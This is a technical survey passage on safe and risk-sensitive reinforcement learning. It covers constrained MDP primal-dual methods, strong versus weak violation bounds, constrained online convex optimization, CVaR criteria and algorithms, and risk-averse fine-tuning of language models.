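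### A price on harm

The most widely used algorithms for CMDPs put a price λ on harm and let the learner maximize reward minus what it pays:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-b\big).$$

These are primal-dual methods, in which the policy is the primal variable and the price the dual one. In each episode, the algorithm first estimates what every action is worth at the current price, counting its later consequences. Call this estimate $Q_t(s,a)$ for action a in state s. It then makes valuable actions more likely and adjusts the price:

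$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_t+\eta\,(C(\pi_t)-b)\big).$$

The step size η controls how fast both change. The penalty goes up after an episode over budget and down after one under budget, and the algorithms also cap it. Since the learner doesn't know C, it uses an optimistic estimate, as in UCB1. For harm, optimism means treating an unfamiliar action as safer than the evidence so far suggests. Some violations are unavoidable because a learner with no prior knowledge can't find out that an action is unsafe without trying it.

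A small example shows how the penalty λ per unit of harm changes during learning. In each episode, the learner chooses once between a risky action, with reward 1 and harm 1, and a safe action, with reward 0 and harm 0. The harm budget is 0.5 per episode on average, so the best policy within the budget takes the risky action half the time. After the penalty, the risky action is worth 1 − λ and the safe action is worth 0. The learner knows all the rewards and harms. It starts by taking the risky action 50% of the time, with a penalty of zero, and uses a step size of 0.01.

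The penalty for harm starts at zero, so the risky share rises, harm exceeds its limit and the penalty begins to increase. When the penalty reaches 1, the two actions are worth the same, but by then the risky share is about 90%. Harm is still far over the limit, so the penalty keeps rising while the share falls. By the time the share is back at 50%, the penalty is about 2. The learner overshoots, and the share drops to about 10% before it recovers, by which time the penalty has fallen to zero. This cycle repeats about every 1,400 episodes.

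The swings never die out, but their average is safe. Except that it can't go below zero, the Lagrange multiplier equals the running weak violation times the step size. If the multiplier stays below about 2, the weak violation therefore stays below about 200 however long the deployment lasts. The strong violation, however, grows by about 0.14 per episode and reaches about 140,000 after a million episodes. Classical guarantees for primal-dual methods concern the average. They show that picking one of the learner's past policies at random would come close to the best safe policy, but people in a deployment experience the individual policies rather than their average.

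### The standard method on both scores

Müller and colleagues tested whether this matters outside theory. They generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint. Drawing rewards and constraints independently would have made the constraint easy to satisfy, so they made safety fall roughly as reward rose. They compared the standard primal-dual method with their modified version, trying six settings of each and averaging the results of the best setting over five runs.

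The standard method did better than the modified version on both weak scores but worse on the strong scores. Its total strong violation must keep growing in proportion to T, because its swings from episode to episode don't shrink, though the total may look as if it is leveling off. A larger step size made the swings faster but no smaller, as in the example with two actions. A second type of algorithm, which replans the whole policy after each change in the penalty for violations, behaved the same way.

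The environment is tiny and artificial, and the researchers built the conflict between reward and safety into it. The experiment shows that the choice of sum can reverse a ranking, but not how often it would do so in practice. The modified version also needed settings chosen by hand. With the settings from the theorem, it took many episodes to show any benefit.

### Algorithms for the strong sum

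Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta drew attention to the problem in 2020. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) report in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* that the 2020 work's algorithms based on linear programming kept strong regret and strong violation to order √T. These algorithms are slow because they work with the frequency of every combination of state and action and solve a large optimization problem in each episode. The 2020 work's primal-dual algorithms were much faster but had guarantees only for the weak sums, which left open whether a fast algorithm could control the strong ones.

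A first answer came from Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm reaches √T for both strong sums, but the operator must already have a policy that meets the budget with room to spare, and must know a lower bound on how much room. The learner repeats this policy for an initial period to gather data before it explores. For a race car, the policy could be one that drives arbitrarily slowly but never leaves the track. (With a known safe policy, some other algorithms avoid violations altogether.)

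The 2024 algorithm by Müller and colleagues doesn't need a known safe policy. It dampens the swings with regularization, which adds two terms whose strength is τ. One rewards the policy for remaining random, and the other makes the price leak away a little in every episode:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\tau)\lambda_t+\eta\,(C(\pi_t)-b)\big).$$

Both damp the swings. In the example with two actions, τ = 0.1 makes the swings die out, but the risky share settles at about 60% instead of 50%, because the price decays unless continued violation keeps it up. The algorithm therefore has to use a smaller τ in longer deployments, which also damps the swings less. Balancing the two effects gives strong regret and strong violation of order $T^{0.93}$.

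This was the first proof that a primal-dual method can violate a limit in only a vanishing share of episodes. $T^{0.93}$ is barely sublinear, though. Halving the bound on average violation per episode takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a √T bound.

Stradi and colleagues reached √T later in 2024 by changing how the algorithm sets the penalty per unit of harm over budget. Their penalty is zero if the current policy's estimated harm is within budget and a fixed maximum if it isn't. The maximum is (H + 1)/ρ, where ρ is the room that the safest policy leaves under the budget. In the example with two actions, H is 1 and ρ is 0.5, so the maximum penalty is 4. A policy with a risky share of 60% then earns 0.6 and loses 4 × 0.1 for its excess harm, which leaves 0.2, while the best safe policy keeps 0.5. Going over budget is never worthwhile, and because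 the penalty depends only on the current policy, earlier safe episodes don't reduce the penalty for later violations.

The operator must supply ρ, which may be hard to know in advance. The 2026 algorithm by Stradi and colleagues works even when no policy stays strictly within the limit, and its regret and strong violation also grow on the order of √T. But it returns to optimizing over state and action frequencies in every episode.

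### A margin that shrinks with experience

A strong violation of order √T still grows without limit, and the bound doesn't show which episodes are unsafe. If an operator stops the learning and keeps the latest policy, that policy could be unsafe. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) address both problems in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* with an algorithm called FlexDOME. Their concerns include stress on power-grid equipment, which accumulates, and automated anesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible damage.

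FlexDOME keeps the regularization but makes the learner aim for b − ε_t instead of the real budget b, where ε_t is a safety margin. In the two-action example, regularization with τ = 0.1 pushed harm up to about 0.6. With a margin of 0.1, the learner aims for 0.4, regularization pushes harm up by 0.1, and the risky share settles at exactly 50%.

Earlier algorithms also used margins, but only to keep the weak violation constant. For that, the margins merely have to add up to as much as the errors do, so a large margin in one episode can cover a large error in another. The strong sum requires the margin to cover the error in each episode separately. Zuo and colleagues show that the violation in episode t is at most

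$$\max\big(\text{learning error}_t+\text{regularization error}_t-\varepsilon_t,\ 0\big).$$

They then work out how fast each error falls. The slowest errors, which come from regularization and from not yet knowing the environment, fall roughly as $t^{-1/6}$. The margin therefore also falls as $t^{-1/6}$, but it starts higher, so from some episode on it covers all the errors and violations stop. Total strong violation is then nearly constant, growing no faster than a power of the logarithm of T.

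Keeping a margin below the budget makes the learner give up reward that a safe policy could have earned. Since $t^{-1/6}$ falls very slowly, a margin that starts at 1 is still 0.32 after 1,000 episodes and 0.1 after a million. Over T episodes, the margins add up to about $1.2\,T^{5/6}$, and strong regret grows at the same rate. After a million episodes that sum is 120,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, before multiplying either by its constant. According to Zuo and colleagues, no other schedule for the margin and regularization would give this kind of algorithm a √T rate.

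A nearly constant bound can still be large. The proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode until the margin is small enough for the rest of the argument to apply. The number of such episodes is of the order of $(H^3C_B)^3$, where $C_B$ is a constant that depends on the size of the problem. With five steps per episode and $C_B=1$, this is about two million, so a deployment of a million episodes could end while the proof still allows the largest violation in every episode.

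The experiments are more encouraging, but Zuo and colleagues ran them with the theoretical margin multiplied by 10⁻⁵ because the full margin was too cautious. In random CMDPs with 20 states, five actions and five steps, FlexDOME's violation stayed close to zero in each episode, while the violations of two earlier primal-dual methods kept accumulating. With a fixed budget, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the better of those two methods. When the researchers removed the regularization, the swings came back. The results support combining damping with a margin, but an operator would have to find the right margin by trial and error.

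### Limits on every step

An episode budget still lets a policy offset high expected harm at one step with low expected harm at others. With five steps and a budget of 0.5, a policy may do expected harm of 0.4 at one step if it does none at the other four. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) limits each step instead and adds up every excess. Under a limit of 0.1 per step, the same policy has a violation of 0.3.

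Step-wise limits require the learner to look ahead, since a harmless action may lead to a state where every available action exceeds the limit. An action counts as safe only if its expected harm is within the limit and every state it can lead to has a safe action. The algorithm determines which actions are safe by working backward from the last step, using estimates of harm and the transitions it has seen so far. It keeps each action as a candidate until the evidence rules it out, and it picks the candidate with the highest estimated reward.

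How long this takes depends on the size of the excess and on how rare the dead ends are. Ruling out an action that exceeds the limit by 0.1 takes on the order of 1/0.1², or 100, tries. If another action is harmless in itself but leads, once in 1,000 times, to a dead end where the only two actions both exceed the limit by 0.1, Zuo and colleagues' formula gives 200 × 1,000, or 200,000, tries. Their lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid some difficulty of this kind.

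Total violation grows at most as √T. If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least some fixed amount, violation grows only as a power of ln T. Limits may even make rewards easier to learn. When they exclude actions with unpredictable results, the rewards of the remaining policies vary less, and the learner needs fewer episodes to compare those policies.

The algorithm explores less when an action's rewards have been consistent, but Zuo and colleagues deliberately don't apply this rule to harm. Suppose an action causes 1 unit of harm in 2% of cases and the limit on expected harm is 0.01. The action's expected harm is twice the limit, but there is a 36% chance that 50 tries will show no harm. A learner that took this clean record as a sign of low variance would become confident too early.

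### Limits that change along the way

All these models assume that the budget and the probabilities of harm stay the same. Constrained online convex optimization drops this assumption. In each round the learner picks a point $x_t$ from a convex region in $d$ dimensions, such as a division of computing capacity among $d$ services. It learns the round's loss function $f_t$ and its limit, $g_t(x)\le 0$, only after choosing. An adversary may choose both functions, provided they are convex, or bowl-shaped. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed point, and strong violation is the sum of $\max(g_t(x_t),0)$ over all rounds.

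As Stradi and colleagues recount in their 2026 paper, Mannor and co-authors proved in 2009 that when an adversary chooses the limits, no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation against the best fixed policy that satisfies those limits in hindsight. That policy may exceed the limits in early rounds if later rounds leave enough slack, but the learner must act before it knows whether they will.

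Researchers have found two ways around this. Stradi and colleagues lower the learner's target to a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward possible without the limits, where ρ is the margin by which the safest policy stays within the limits at its worst step. If ρ is 0.25, the target is a fifth of that reward. Even with this lower target, the guarantee covers only the weak violation. Researchers in constrained online convex optimization instead require the comparator to meet the limit in every round.

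Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, credit Mannor and co-authors and Mahdavi and co-authors with the first trade-offs between regret and violation. The 2012 work by Mahdavi and co-authors belongs to a line of research with a fixed, known limit. Algorithms in this line let the learner stray outside the limit mainly to save time, because finding the nearest permitted point in every round takes a lot of computation. Some later algorithms for changing limits have a parameter that trades regret against violation. One from 2023 has regret of order √T and violation of order $T^{3/4}$ at one setting, and regret of order $T^{3/4}$ and violation of order $T^{5/8}$ at another.

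In 2024, Sinha and Vaze reduced both regret and cumulative violation to about √T, apart from a logarithmic factor in the violation. Their algorithm adds the violation so far to the current loss and takes a small step downhill on the combined function. For a time, researchers widely believed that no algorithm with regret of order √T could achieve lower violation in two or more dimensions.

*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, March 2026) disproved this for two dimensions by showing that violation can be as low as $T^{1/3}$. The algorithm, which Vaze and Sinha had proposed a year earlier, keeps track of the region that satisfies every limit so far. After each round, it takes a step downhill on the latest loss, then moves to the nearest point in that region. The learner can therefore violate a limit only when a new one excludes the point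 it has just picked.

The proof measures what each cut removes. Let p be the depth of the cut, which bounds the violation up to a constant, and w its width across the region. The cut reduces the area by at least pw/2 and the perimeter by at least

$$\sqrt{p^2+\tfrac{w^2}{4}}-\tfrac{w}{2}.$$

If the cut is narrow, the perimeter shrinks roughly in proportion to p. The region's perimeter is finite, so the depths of all narrow cuts add up to at most a constant. If the cut is wide, the perimeter shrinks by about p²/w, and multiplying this by the loss of area gives about p³/2. The total depth is greatest when T wide cuts share the area and perimeter equally. Each then removes about 1/T of both, so p³ is of order 1/T² and p is of order $T^{-2/3}$. Over T rounds, the total depth is therefore of order $T^{1/3}$.

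Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that this algorithm's true cumulative violation in two dimensions is a constant. Their follow-up, *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026), disproves this with a case in which the loss functions move the learner from point to point around the edge of a disc, while each new limit cuts off a thin sliver containing the learner's current point. About $T^{3/4}$ slivers, each with a depth of about $T^{-1/2}$, add up to a violation of order $T^{1/4}$.

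In d dimensions the lower bound for this algorithm is $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$. This is $T^{0.45}$ in ten dimensions, and as d grows it approaches √T, the upper bound that another 2026 paper proved for every dimension. The algorithm therefore offers little improvement on √T for a system that adjusts many quantities at once. It is still unknown whether a different algorithm could do better, because the best lower bound for all algorithms is of order √d, which doesn't grow with T.

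Zhang and colleagues study random limits and ask how sure an operator can be about a single run. Their violation score is lenient: for each limit, it adds up the amounts over or under the limit across all rounds and only then discards a negative total, so safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. Even so, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the leading term of the violation bound by 50, while the regret bound with one limit rises by only about half. The violation bound comes from a crude way of turning an average over runs into a guarantee for one run, and nobody has yet found a better one for this setting.

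### What a clean record can hide

A learner with zero strong violation can still do a lot of harm. With a budget of 0.5, a policy whose harm is 0.49 in every episode has no violations but does total harm of 490,000 over a million episodes. Harm usually ends up close to the budget when safety and reward conflict, because the best safe policy then uses the whole budget. In the example with two actions, that policy takes the risky one exactly half the time. If the limit is set at the most harm people could tolerate, the learner will probably cause about that much.

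A count of violations ignores how far each one exceeds the limit. The sum of the excesses doesn't show how large each one was either, since it is the same for 10,000 episodes that exceed the limit by 0.1 as for 200 that exceed it by 5.

Using expected harm also allows a form of offsetting that the strong sum was meant to exclude. A learner that alternated between expected harms of 0.7 and 0.3 had a strong violation of 100 after 1,000 episodes. Suppose it instead flips a fair coin before each episode to choose between the same two policies. It now follows a single randomized policy with an expected harm of 0.5, which is within the limit, so its strong violation is zero even though people face the same risks as before. The best safe policy in a CMDP is often randomized, so this example is not contrived.

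An expected-harm budget can even favor the more dangerous of two options. Of the two policies compared earlier, one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing harm of 60, and the other does harm of 0.1 every time. Under a budget of 0.08, the first is safe, because its expected harm is 0.06, and the second is not. If these are the only options, the learner has to use the first at least half the time to stay within budget. Always using the first gives no violation, while always using the second gives a strong violation of 20,000 after a million episodes. Step-wise limits have the same weakness, because they also cap expected harm. Summing violations based on the harm that actually happened would reverse the order, but the CMDP guarantees described here don't cover that sum.

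## CVaR and the average of the worst outcomes

A limit on expected harm can favor a policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 60 units of harm over one that always causes 0.1 units. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm over the worst fraction α of outcomes, ranks the second policy as safer for every α below 60%.

CVaR can describe a record of past episodes or a policy. For a policy, the outcomes are everything that could happen in one episode, weighted by probability. Most research on learning uses the policy version. A learner can do well on one version and badly on the other.

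### From a threshold to an average

CVaR builds on an older measure from finance, value at risk (VaR). VaR at level α is the smallest amount that harm exceeds with probability at most α. Suppose a treatment does no harm in 90% of cases, harm of 4 in 8% and harm of 20 in 2%. At α = 5%, VaR is 4, because only 2% of cases exceed 4 while 10% exceed any lower amount. VaR marks only where the worst 5% of cases begin, so it would still be 4 if the worst harm were 2,000 instead of 20. CVaR is the average harm across that worst 5%, which consists of the 2% of cases at 20 and another 3% at 4, so it is 10.4.

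Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed in 2000 how to compute VaR and minimize CVaR at the same time. For harm h, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(h)=\min_x\Big\{x+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h-x,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For the treatment, the expression in braces is 14.4 at x = 0, 10.4 at x = 4 and 14 at x = 10. Raising x by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts about P(h > x)/α from the second. This lowers the total as long as P(h > x) is above α, so the minimum lies at VaR. The formula is useful for learning because, once x is fixed, only an ordinary expectation remains, which standard algorithms can minimize.

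As α falls from 100% to 2%, the treatment's CVaR rises from 0.72, the plain average, to 20, the worst outcome, and it stays at 20 for any smaller α.

CVaR became popular partly because, unlike VaR, it is coherent, as Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) note in *Return Capping*. The most important property of a coherent measure here is that the figure for two combined risks is never higher than the sum of their separate figures. Suppose a robot has two independent components, each with a 4% chance of doing harm of 10 in an episode. At α = 5%, each component has a VaR of 0, but the robot has a VaR of 10 because the chance that at least one component fails is 7.84%. The CVaR of each component is 8, and that of the robot is 10.3, well below the sum of 16. If the components always failed together, the robot's CVaR would be exactly 16. An engineer who limits the CVaR of every component therefore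 also limits the CVaR of the whole robot, however the failures are related.

Within the tail, though, CVaR is an ordinary average. A system that causes harm of 10 in 5% of episodes and one that causes harm of 1,000 in 0.05% of episodes both have a CVaR of 10 at the 5% level. Anyone who doubts that harms of such different sizes can be added together has the same reason to doubt CVaR.

### A plan the learner would abandon

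When an episode has several steps, the tail can change as the episode unfolds. Suppose 10% of patients develop a complication after the first step of a treatment, while the others come to no harm. At the second step, the system must choose whether to wait or operate on the patients with the complication. Waiting always causes a harm of 5. Operating causes a harm of 2 in 90% of cases and 20 in the other 10%.

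When α = 10% and CVaR is computed at the start, the worst 10% of episodes are exactly those with the complication. CVaR is then the average harm in those episodes, which is 5 with waiting and 3.8 with operating, so the best plan is to operate. But a learner that recomputes CVaR once a complication occurs compares 5 for waiting with 20 for operating, the harm in the worst tenth of operations, and decides to wait. This change of plan raises the CVaR of the whole episode from 3.8 to 5.

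*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) calls time consistency the most basic requirement for long-run planning. Time consistency means that decision-makers can count on their future selves to carry out their current plans. Using CVaR with the same tail fraction at every stage breaks this requirement.

One solution is to keep using the threshold x set at the start. In the example x can be 0, and a learner that minimizes the expected harm above 0 will operate as planned. In general, such a learner also has to remember how much harm the episode has already done, because a little more harm doesn't affect the score when the total is well below the threshold, but every unit does when the total is above it. The best policy for episode-level CVaR therefore generally depends on history, as Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*.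 Many practical algorithms nevertheless learn policies that depend only on the current situation, because such policies are simpler.

The other solution is to change the criterion to iterated CVaR, which applies the tail average at every step, working backward from the last. In the example, the CVaR at the second step is 5 for waiting and 20 for operating, so the learner waits. At the first step, the worst 10% of what can happen next is a complication with a value of 5, so the whole episode scores 5. This plan remains the best one under the criterion at every step. Waiting does more harm on average than operating, but it removes the 1% chance of a harm of 20.

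Iterated CVaR can be far more cautious than α suggests. In *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Wang and Huang (2022) describe a treatment with two stages, each with a 5% chance of going badly. If both go badly, the patient dies, which counts as a harm of 1. If one does, the harm is 0.4, and if neither does, the patient is cured. The chance of death is 0.25%. At α = 5%, episode-level CVaR is 0.43, but iterated CVaR is 1, as it would be if death were certain, because it takes the worst 5% of the worst 5%, which here includes only deaths.

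In Du and colleagues' example, the second treatment has a 1% chance of going badly at each stage, and going badly once causes a harm of 0.5. They compute an episode-level CVaR of 0.501 for it and conclude that this criterion would choose the first, deadlier treatment. That figure is wrong because it counts a harm of 0.5 in almost all of the worst 5% of cases, though this harm occurs in only 1.98% of all cases. The correct value is 0.2, so both criteria choose the safer treatment. The operation example shows that they are still right in general that episode-level CVaR may accept a small chance of disaster that iterated CVaR avoids.

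They recommend the iterated form where some states are unacceptable, as in flying an unmanned helicopter, and the episode-level form where bad situations are merely expensive, as in finance. Mead and colleagues prefer the episode-level form, citing work in which the iterated form led to behavior that was too cautious or too optimistic. They also find α easier to interpret in the episode-level form. Ease of interpretation seems important for anyone who must approve a system. "The worst 5% of drives" is easy to explain, whereas the iterated score of a five-step episode at α = 5% may depend on a path with a 6-in-a-million probability.

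The main alternative to both is exponential utility. In terms of harm, it scores a policy by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta h}\big],\qquad \beta>0.$$

The score counts every outcome but gives exponentially more weight to larger harms. For the treatment with harms of 0, 4 and 20, it is about 1.5 at β = 0.1 and 16.1 at β = 1. It approaches the plain average as β goes to 0 and the worst outcome as β grows. Computing it step by step gives the same result as computing it for the whole episode, so the problem of the abandoned plan doesn't arise. However, β depends on the unit of harm, and few people could say whether 0.1 or 1 reflects how cautious they want a system to be. Du and colleagues also report that regret bounds for this criterion grow exponentially with β times the number of steps.

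### Learning a cautious policy

The simplest learning problem with CVaR is a bandit in which the best option has the best CVaR, not the best average. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) traces such algorithms back to MARAB, which in 2013 used CVaR to limit how often a learner picks risky options. Later algorithms resemble UCB1 or Thompson sampling with CVaR in place of the mean, and some rule out any option whose CVaR exceeds a limit.

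In *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020) gave the first algorithms proven to match the lowest achievable CVaR regret in long deployments. They assumed bounded rewards, which suits problems tied to physical resources, and tested the algorithms on a simulated farming problem and on artificial problems.

As with safety limits, a learner that relies on trial and error can't measure a harm until it has happened. If an option has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a harm of 60 and otherwise causes none, the learner's estimate of its CVaR stays at 0 until someone has suffered that harm.

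Du and colleagues extend learning to episodes with many steps. Their algorithm works with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so the worst outcomes are the lowest rewards. Like UCBVI, it plans backward from the last step before each episode, but it values every action a in every state s by the tail:

$$Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{r(s,a)+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V_{h+1}(s')\big)+\frac{H}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{L}{n(s,a)}},\ H\Big\}.$$

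The first term is the immediate reward. For the second, the learner sorts the possible next states s′ by their values $V_{h+1}$ and averages the worst share α, using its counts of where the action has led so far. The third is a bonus for uncertainty, where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state and L is a logarithmic term. The cap H is the most reward an episode can yield. The learner takes the action with the highest value, and that value is the value of the state, $V_h(s)$.

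The bonus contains 1/α because a tail average magnifies errors. If the learner's estimate of the probability of a bad next state is off by one percentage point, a plain average shifts by at most 0.01H, but CVaR at α = 5% can shift by 0.2H.

This makes the learner extremely optimistic at first. As long as n is below L/α², the bonus alone reaches the cap, so the action gets the highest possible value however bad its results have been. For example, with five steps, 20 states, four actions, a million episodes and 95% confidence, L is about 24. At α = 5%, an action then keeps the maximum value until the learner has tried it nearly 10,000 times in that state. With ordinary averages, 25 tries would be enough. An algorithm that aims for a cautious policy therefore explores more recklessly, and for longer, than one that ignores risk.

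Regret here is the iterated CVaR of the best policy minus that of the policy in use, added up over all episodes. Apart from a constant and a logarithm, Du and colleagues prove that with high probability it is at most

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{\min}}},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha^{H-1}}}\Big\}\cdot\frac{HS\sqrt{THA}}{\alpha},$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and $w_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state at a given step. At α = 1 this is the bound for ordinary averages. At α = 5% and five steps, 1/α is 20, and the second term of the minimum is 1/√(0.05⁴), or 400. When that term applies, the bound is 20 × 400 = 8,000 times the ordinary one. It applies only if some state is so rare that $w_{\min}$ is below 6 in a million. If the rarest state has a probability of 1%, the first term is 10, and the bound is 200 times the ordinary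 one.

With 20 states and four actions, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the ordinary bound takes 8,000 episodes to drop below the largest possible regret. If the bound is multiplied by 8,000, this takes about 500 billion episodes. Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Du and colleagues construct a problem in which a long chain of unlikely events leads to a state where the choice of action determines the whole score. Any learner must wait for rare visits to that state to find out which action is right. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) extends the approach to problems with too many states to count and to rewards learned from human feedback, and its analysis retains the factor 1/α.

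In practice, the algorithm does better than the bound implies. Du and colleagues tested it with five steps, 13 states, five actions and α = 5%, in 20 runs of up to 10,000 episodes. At each step, four actions led to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The fifth led to 0.4 in 99.9% of cases and to 0 otherwise. Maximizing average reward means choosing one of the first four, which average 0.5. But in the worst 5% of cases those four give 0, while the fifth averages 0.39. The new algorithm had much lower regret than one that maximizes average reward and one based on exponential utility. That isn't surprising, since the experiment scored all three by the criterion that only the new one is designed to optimize.

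### Harm on the way to caution

Low CVaR regret means that the learner soon finds a cautious policy, but it does not cap the harm done along the way. The regret in an episode depends only on the policy in use, so a reckless policy adds the same regret whether or not anybody gets hurt. If each reckless episode adds a fixed amount, regret of order √T allows on the order of √T reckless episodes, a number that keeps growing as the deployment gets longer.

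Suppose a learner runs for a million episodes, causing harm of 60 in each of the first 1,000 and 0.1 in each later one. Its final policy has a CVaR of 0.1 at every α, and the learner's regret against that policy is about 0.06 per episode. The CVaR of the full record at α = 0.1% is 60. A developer might report the final policy's figure while a regulator asks for the full record's, and both would call it CVaR.

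A learner could instead apply caution to its own uncertainty, judging an unfamiliar option by the worse end of what it might turn out to be. That avoids some dangerous experiments, but it also keeps the learner with familiar options for too long. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) simulated a model that used CVaR this way. It switched to a better but less certain option later than a model that used the average, and the delay grew as α fell.

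### Learning from the worst few episodes

Most practical systems have too many states to count. Engineers commonly train them with policy gradients. They run the policy for a batch of episodes, then adjust it to make actions from better episodes more likely. The standard method for optimizing CVaR ranks the episodes in the batch and learns only from the worst fraction α. Mead and colleagues point out that this discards 95% of the data when α = 5%.

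The discarded episodes include all the successes, so a learner that finds a good way of acting early in training learns nothing from it. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this problem blindness to success. Learning can even stop completely. If a robot fails to reach its goal in 30% of episodes and every failure gets the same score, the worst 5% are all equally bad, so nothing in them indicates which actions to change. The paper proves that the chance of escaping such a deadlock falls exponentially as the share of equally bad episodes rises above α.

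The paper proposed starting with all episodes and lowering α gradually, and also sampling dangerous conditions more often. The second remedy requires control over the environment, which a simulator offers, but in deployment it would mean seeking out danger. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a cautious policy with one trained for the best average, which helps most when the two policies agree in most situations.

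Mead and colleagues keep every episode but count any total reward above a cap C as C. The learner gains nothing by making good episodes better, but it still has the data from successful ones. They prove that this leads to the same policy as optimizing CVaR if C equals the VaR of the best policy. That value isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training.

The researchers tested the method in a maze with a short route past a guard and a longer, safe route. The guard is present 20% of the time, and meeting it brings a random penalty with a mean of 32. The penalty for taking the short route therefore averages 6.4 overall, but about 76 in the worst 5% of cases. They trained each method six times at α = 5%. The standard method never learned to reach the goal. A stronger version of it found the safe route twice and the short route once, and failed in the other three runs.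 With capping, the learner found the safe route all six times. But the results depended on the lowest cap the researchers allowed, and when they set it too high, the learner settled on the short route.

Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. A learner can improve VaR step by step using every episode, so they add this signal to the standard CVaR method. They compared methods over ten runs each in a maze, a simulated moon lander and a pole-balancing task, all modified so that the cautious choice was obvious. In the lander task, landing on the right brought a random bonus with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. Only their method landed on the left almost every time by the end of training. It also settled on the safe route in the maze, where return capping did so in only some runs, even with the correct cap.

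The two papers thus disagree about how reliable capping is. They used different mazes, and Luo and Delage updated the policy after only 20 episodes, which at α = 10% leaves the standard method two episodes to learn from. Both papers support the claim that discarding good episodes is wasteful, but neither shows which remedy is best. Luo and Delage have also not proved that their added signal leads to the right policy from an arbitrary start.

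*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) applies CVaR to physical four-legged robots, using the fact that a limit on CVaR also limits the probability of failure. If the average total reward in the worst 5% of runs is at least zero, no more than 5% of runs can end below zero. The reverse isn't true, because a robot might fail in only 1% of runs but so badly that the average of the worst 5% is far below zero.

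### Language models

Developers usually adjust a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores higher on average. A penalty keeps the language model close to the original. Training aims to raise the average score, which a few terrible responses hardly affect.

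Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, changed this procedure to learn from the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. To avoid blindness to success, they started with a model already trained on good examples and used full batches at first, then gradually dropped the better responses until only the worst share α remained. In one task, the small model GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Scores varied considerably across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. In a single run with the larger GPT-J, ordinary RLHF scored −1.51 and the risk-averse version −1.11. The text became slightly less fluent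 by a standard measure.

The experiment shows that concentrating on the worst outcomes improves their scores, but a better score doesn't necessarily mean a better response. One opening called a film awful and its plot stupid, then began a sentence about the acting. The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This is positive, as the reward required, but makes no sense after that opening.

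Training a model for one α fixes that level, but a medical assistant and a tool for writing fiction might need different ones. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a single model whose α the operator can set at the time of use. A small network converts α into weights for five sets of extra parameters, which make the model about 1% larger. Another network predicts, for each prompt, the threshold x in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. They trained the model with α at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the values in between.

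Their results also show how much the choice of α matters. On a test covering 19 kinds of harmful response, where higher scores are safer, they compared versions of a 70-million-parameter model over five runs. The average score for the worst 20% of responses was 8.48 for a version trained at α = 0.1, 5.57 for one trained at 0.9, and 8.54 for the adjustable model. The version trained at 0.1 also scored higher than the one trained at 0.9 on the worst 80% (9.14 to 8.74), so training for the worst cases didn't visibly lower the broader average. But this test scored only harmfulness, so it can't show whether the model became less helpful. On film reviews, the version trained at 0.1 scored higher on the worst 20% (0.66 to 0.29) and lower on the worst 80% (0.79 to 0.89). This is the expected trade-off, but the standard deviations were around 0.25, so the lower score on the worst 80% may be due to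 chance.

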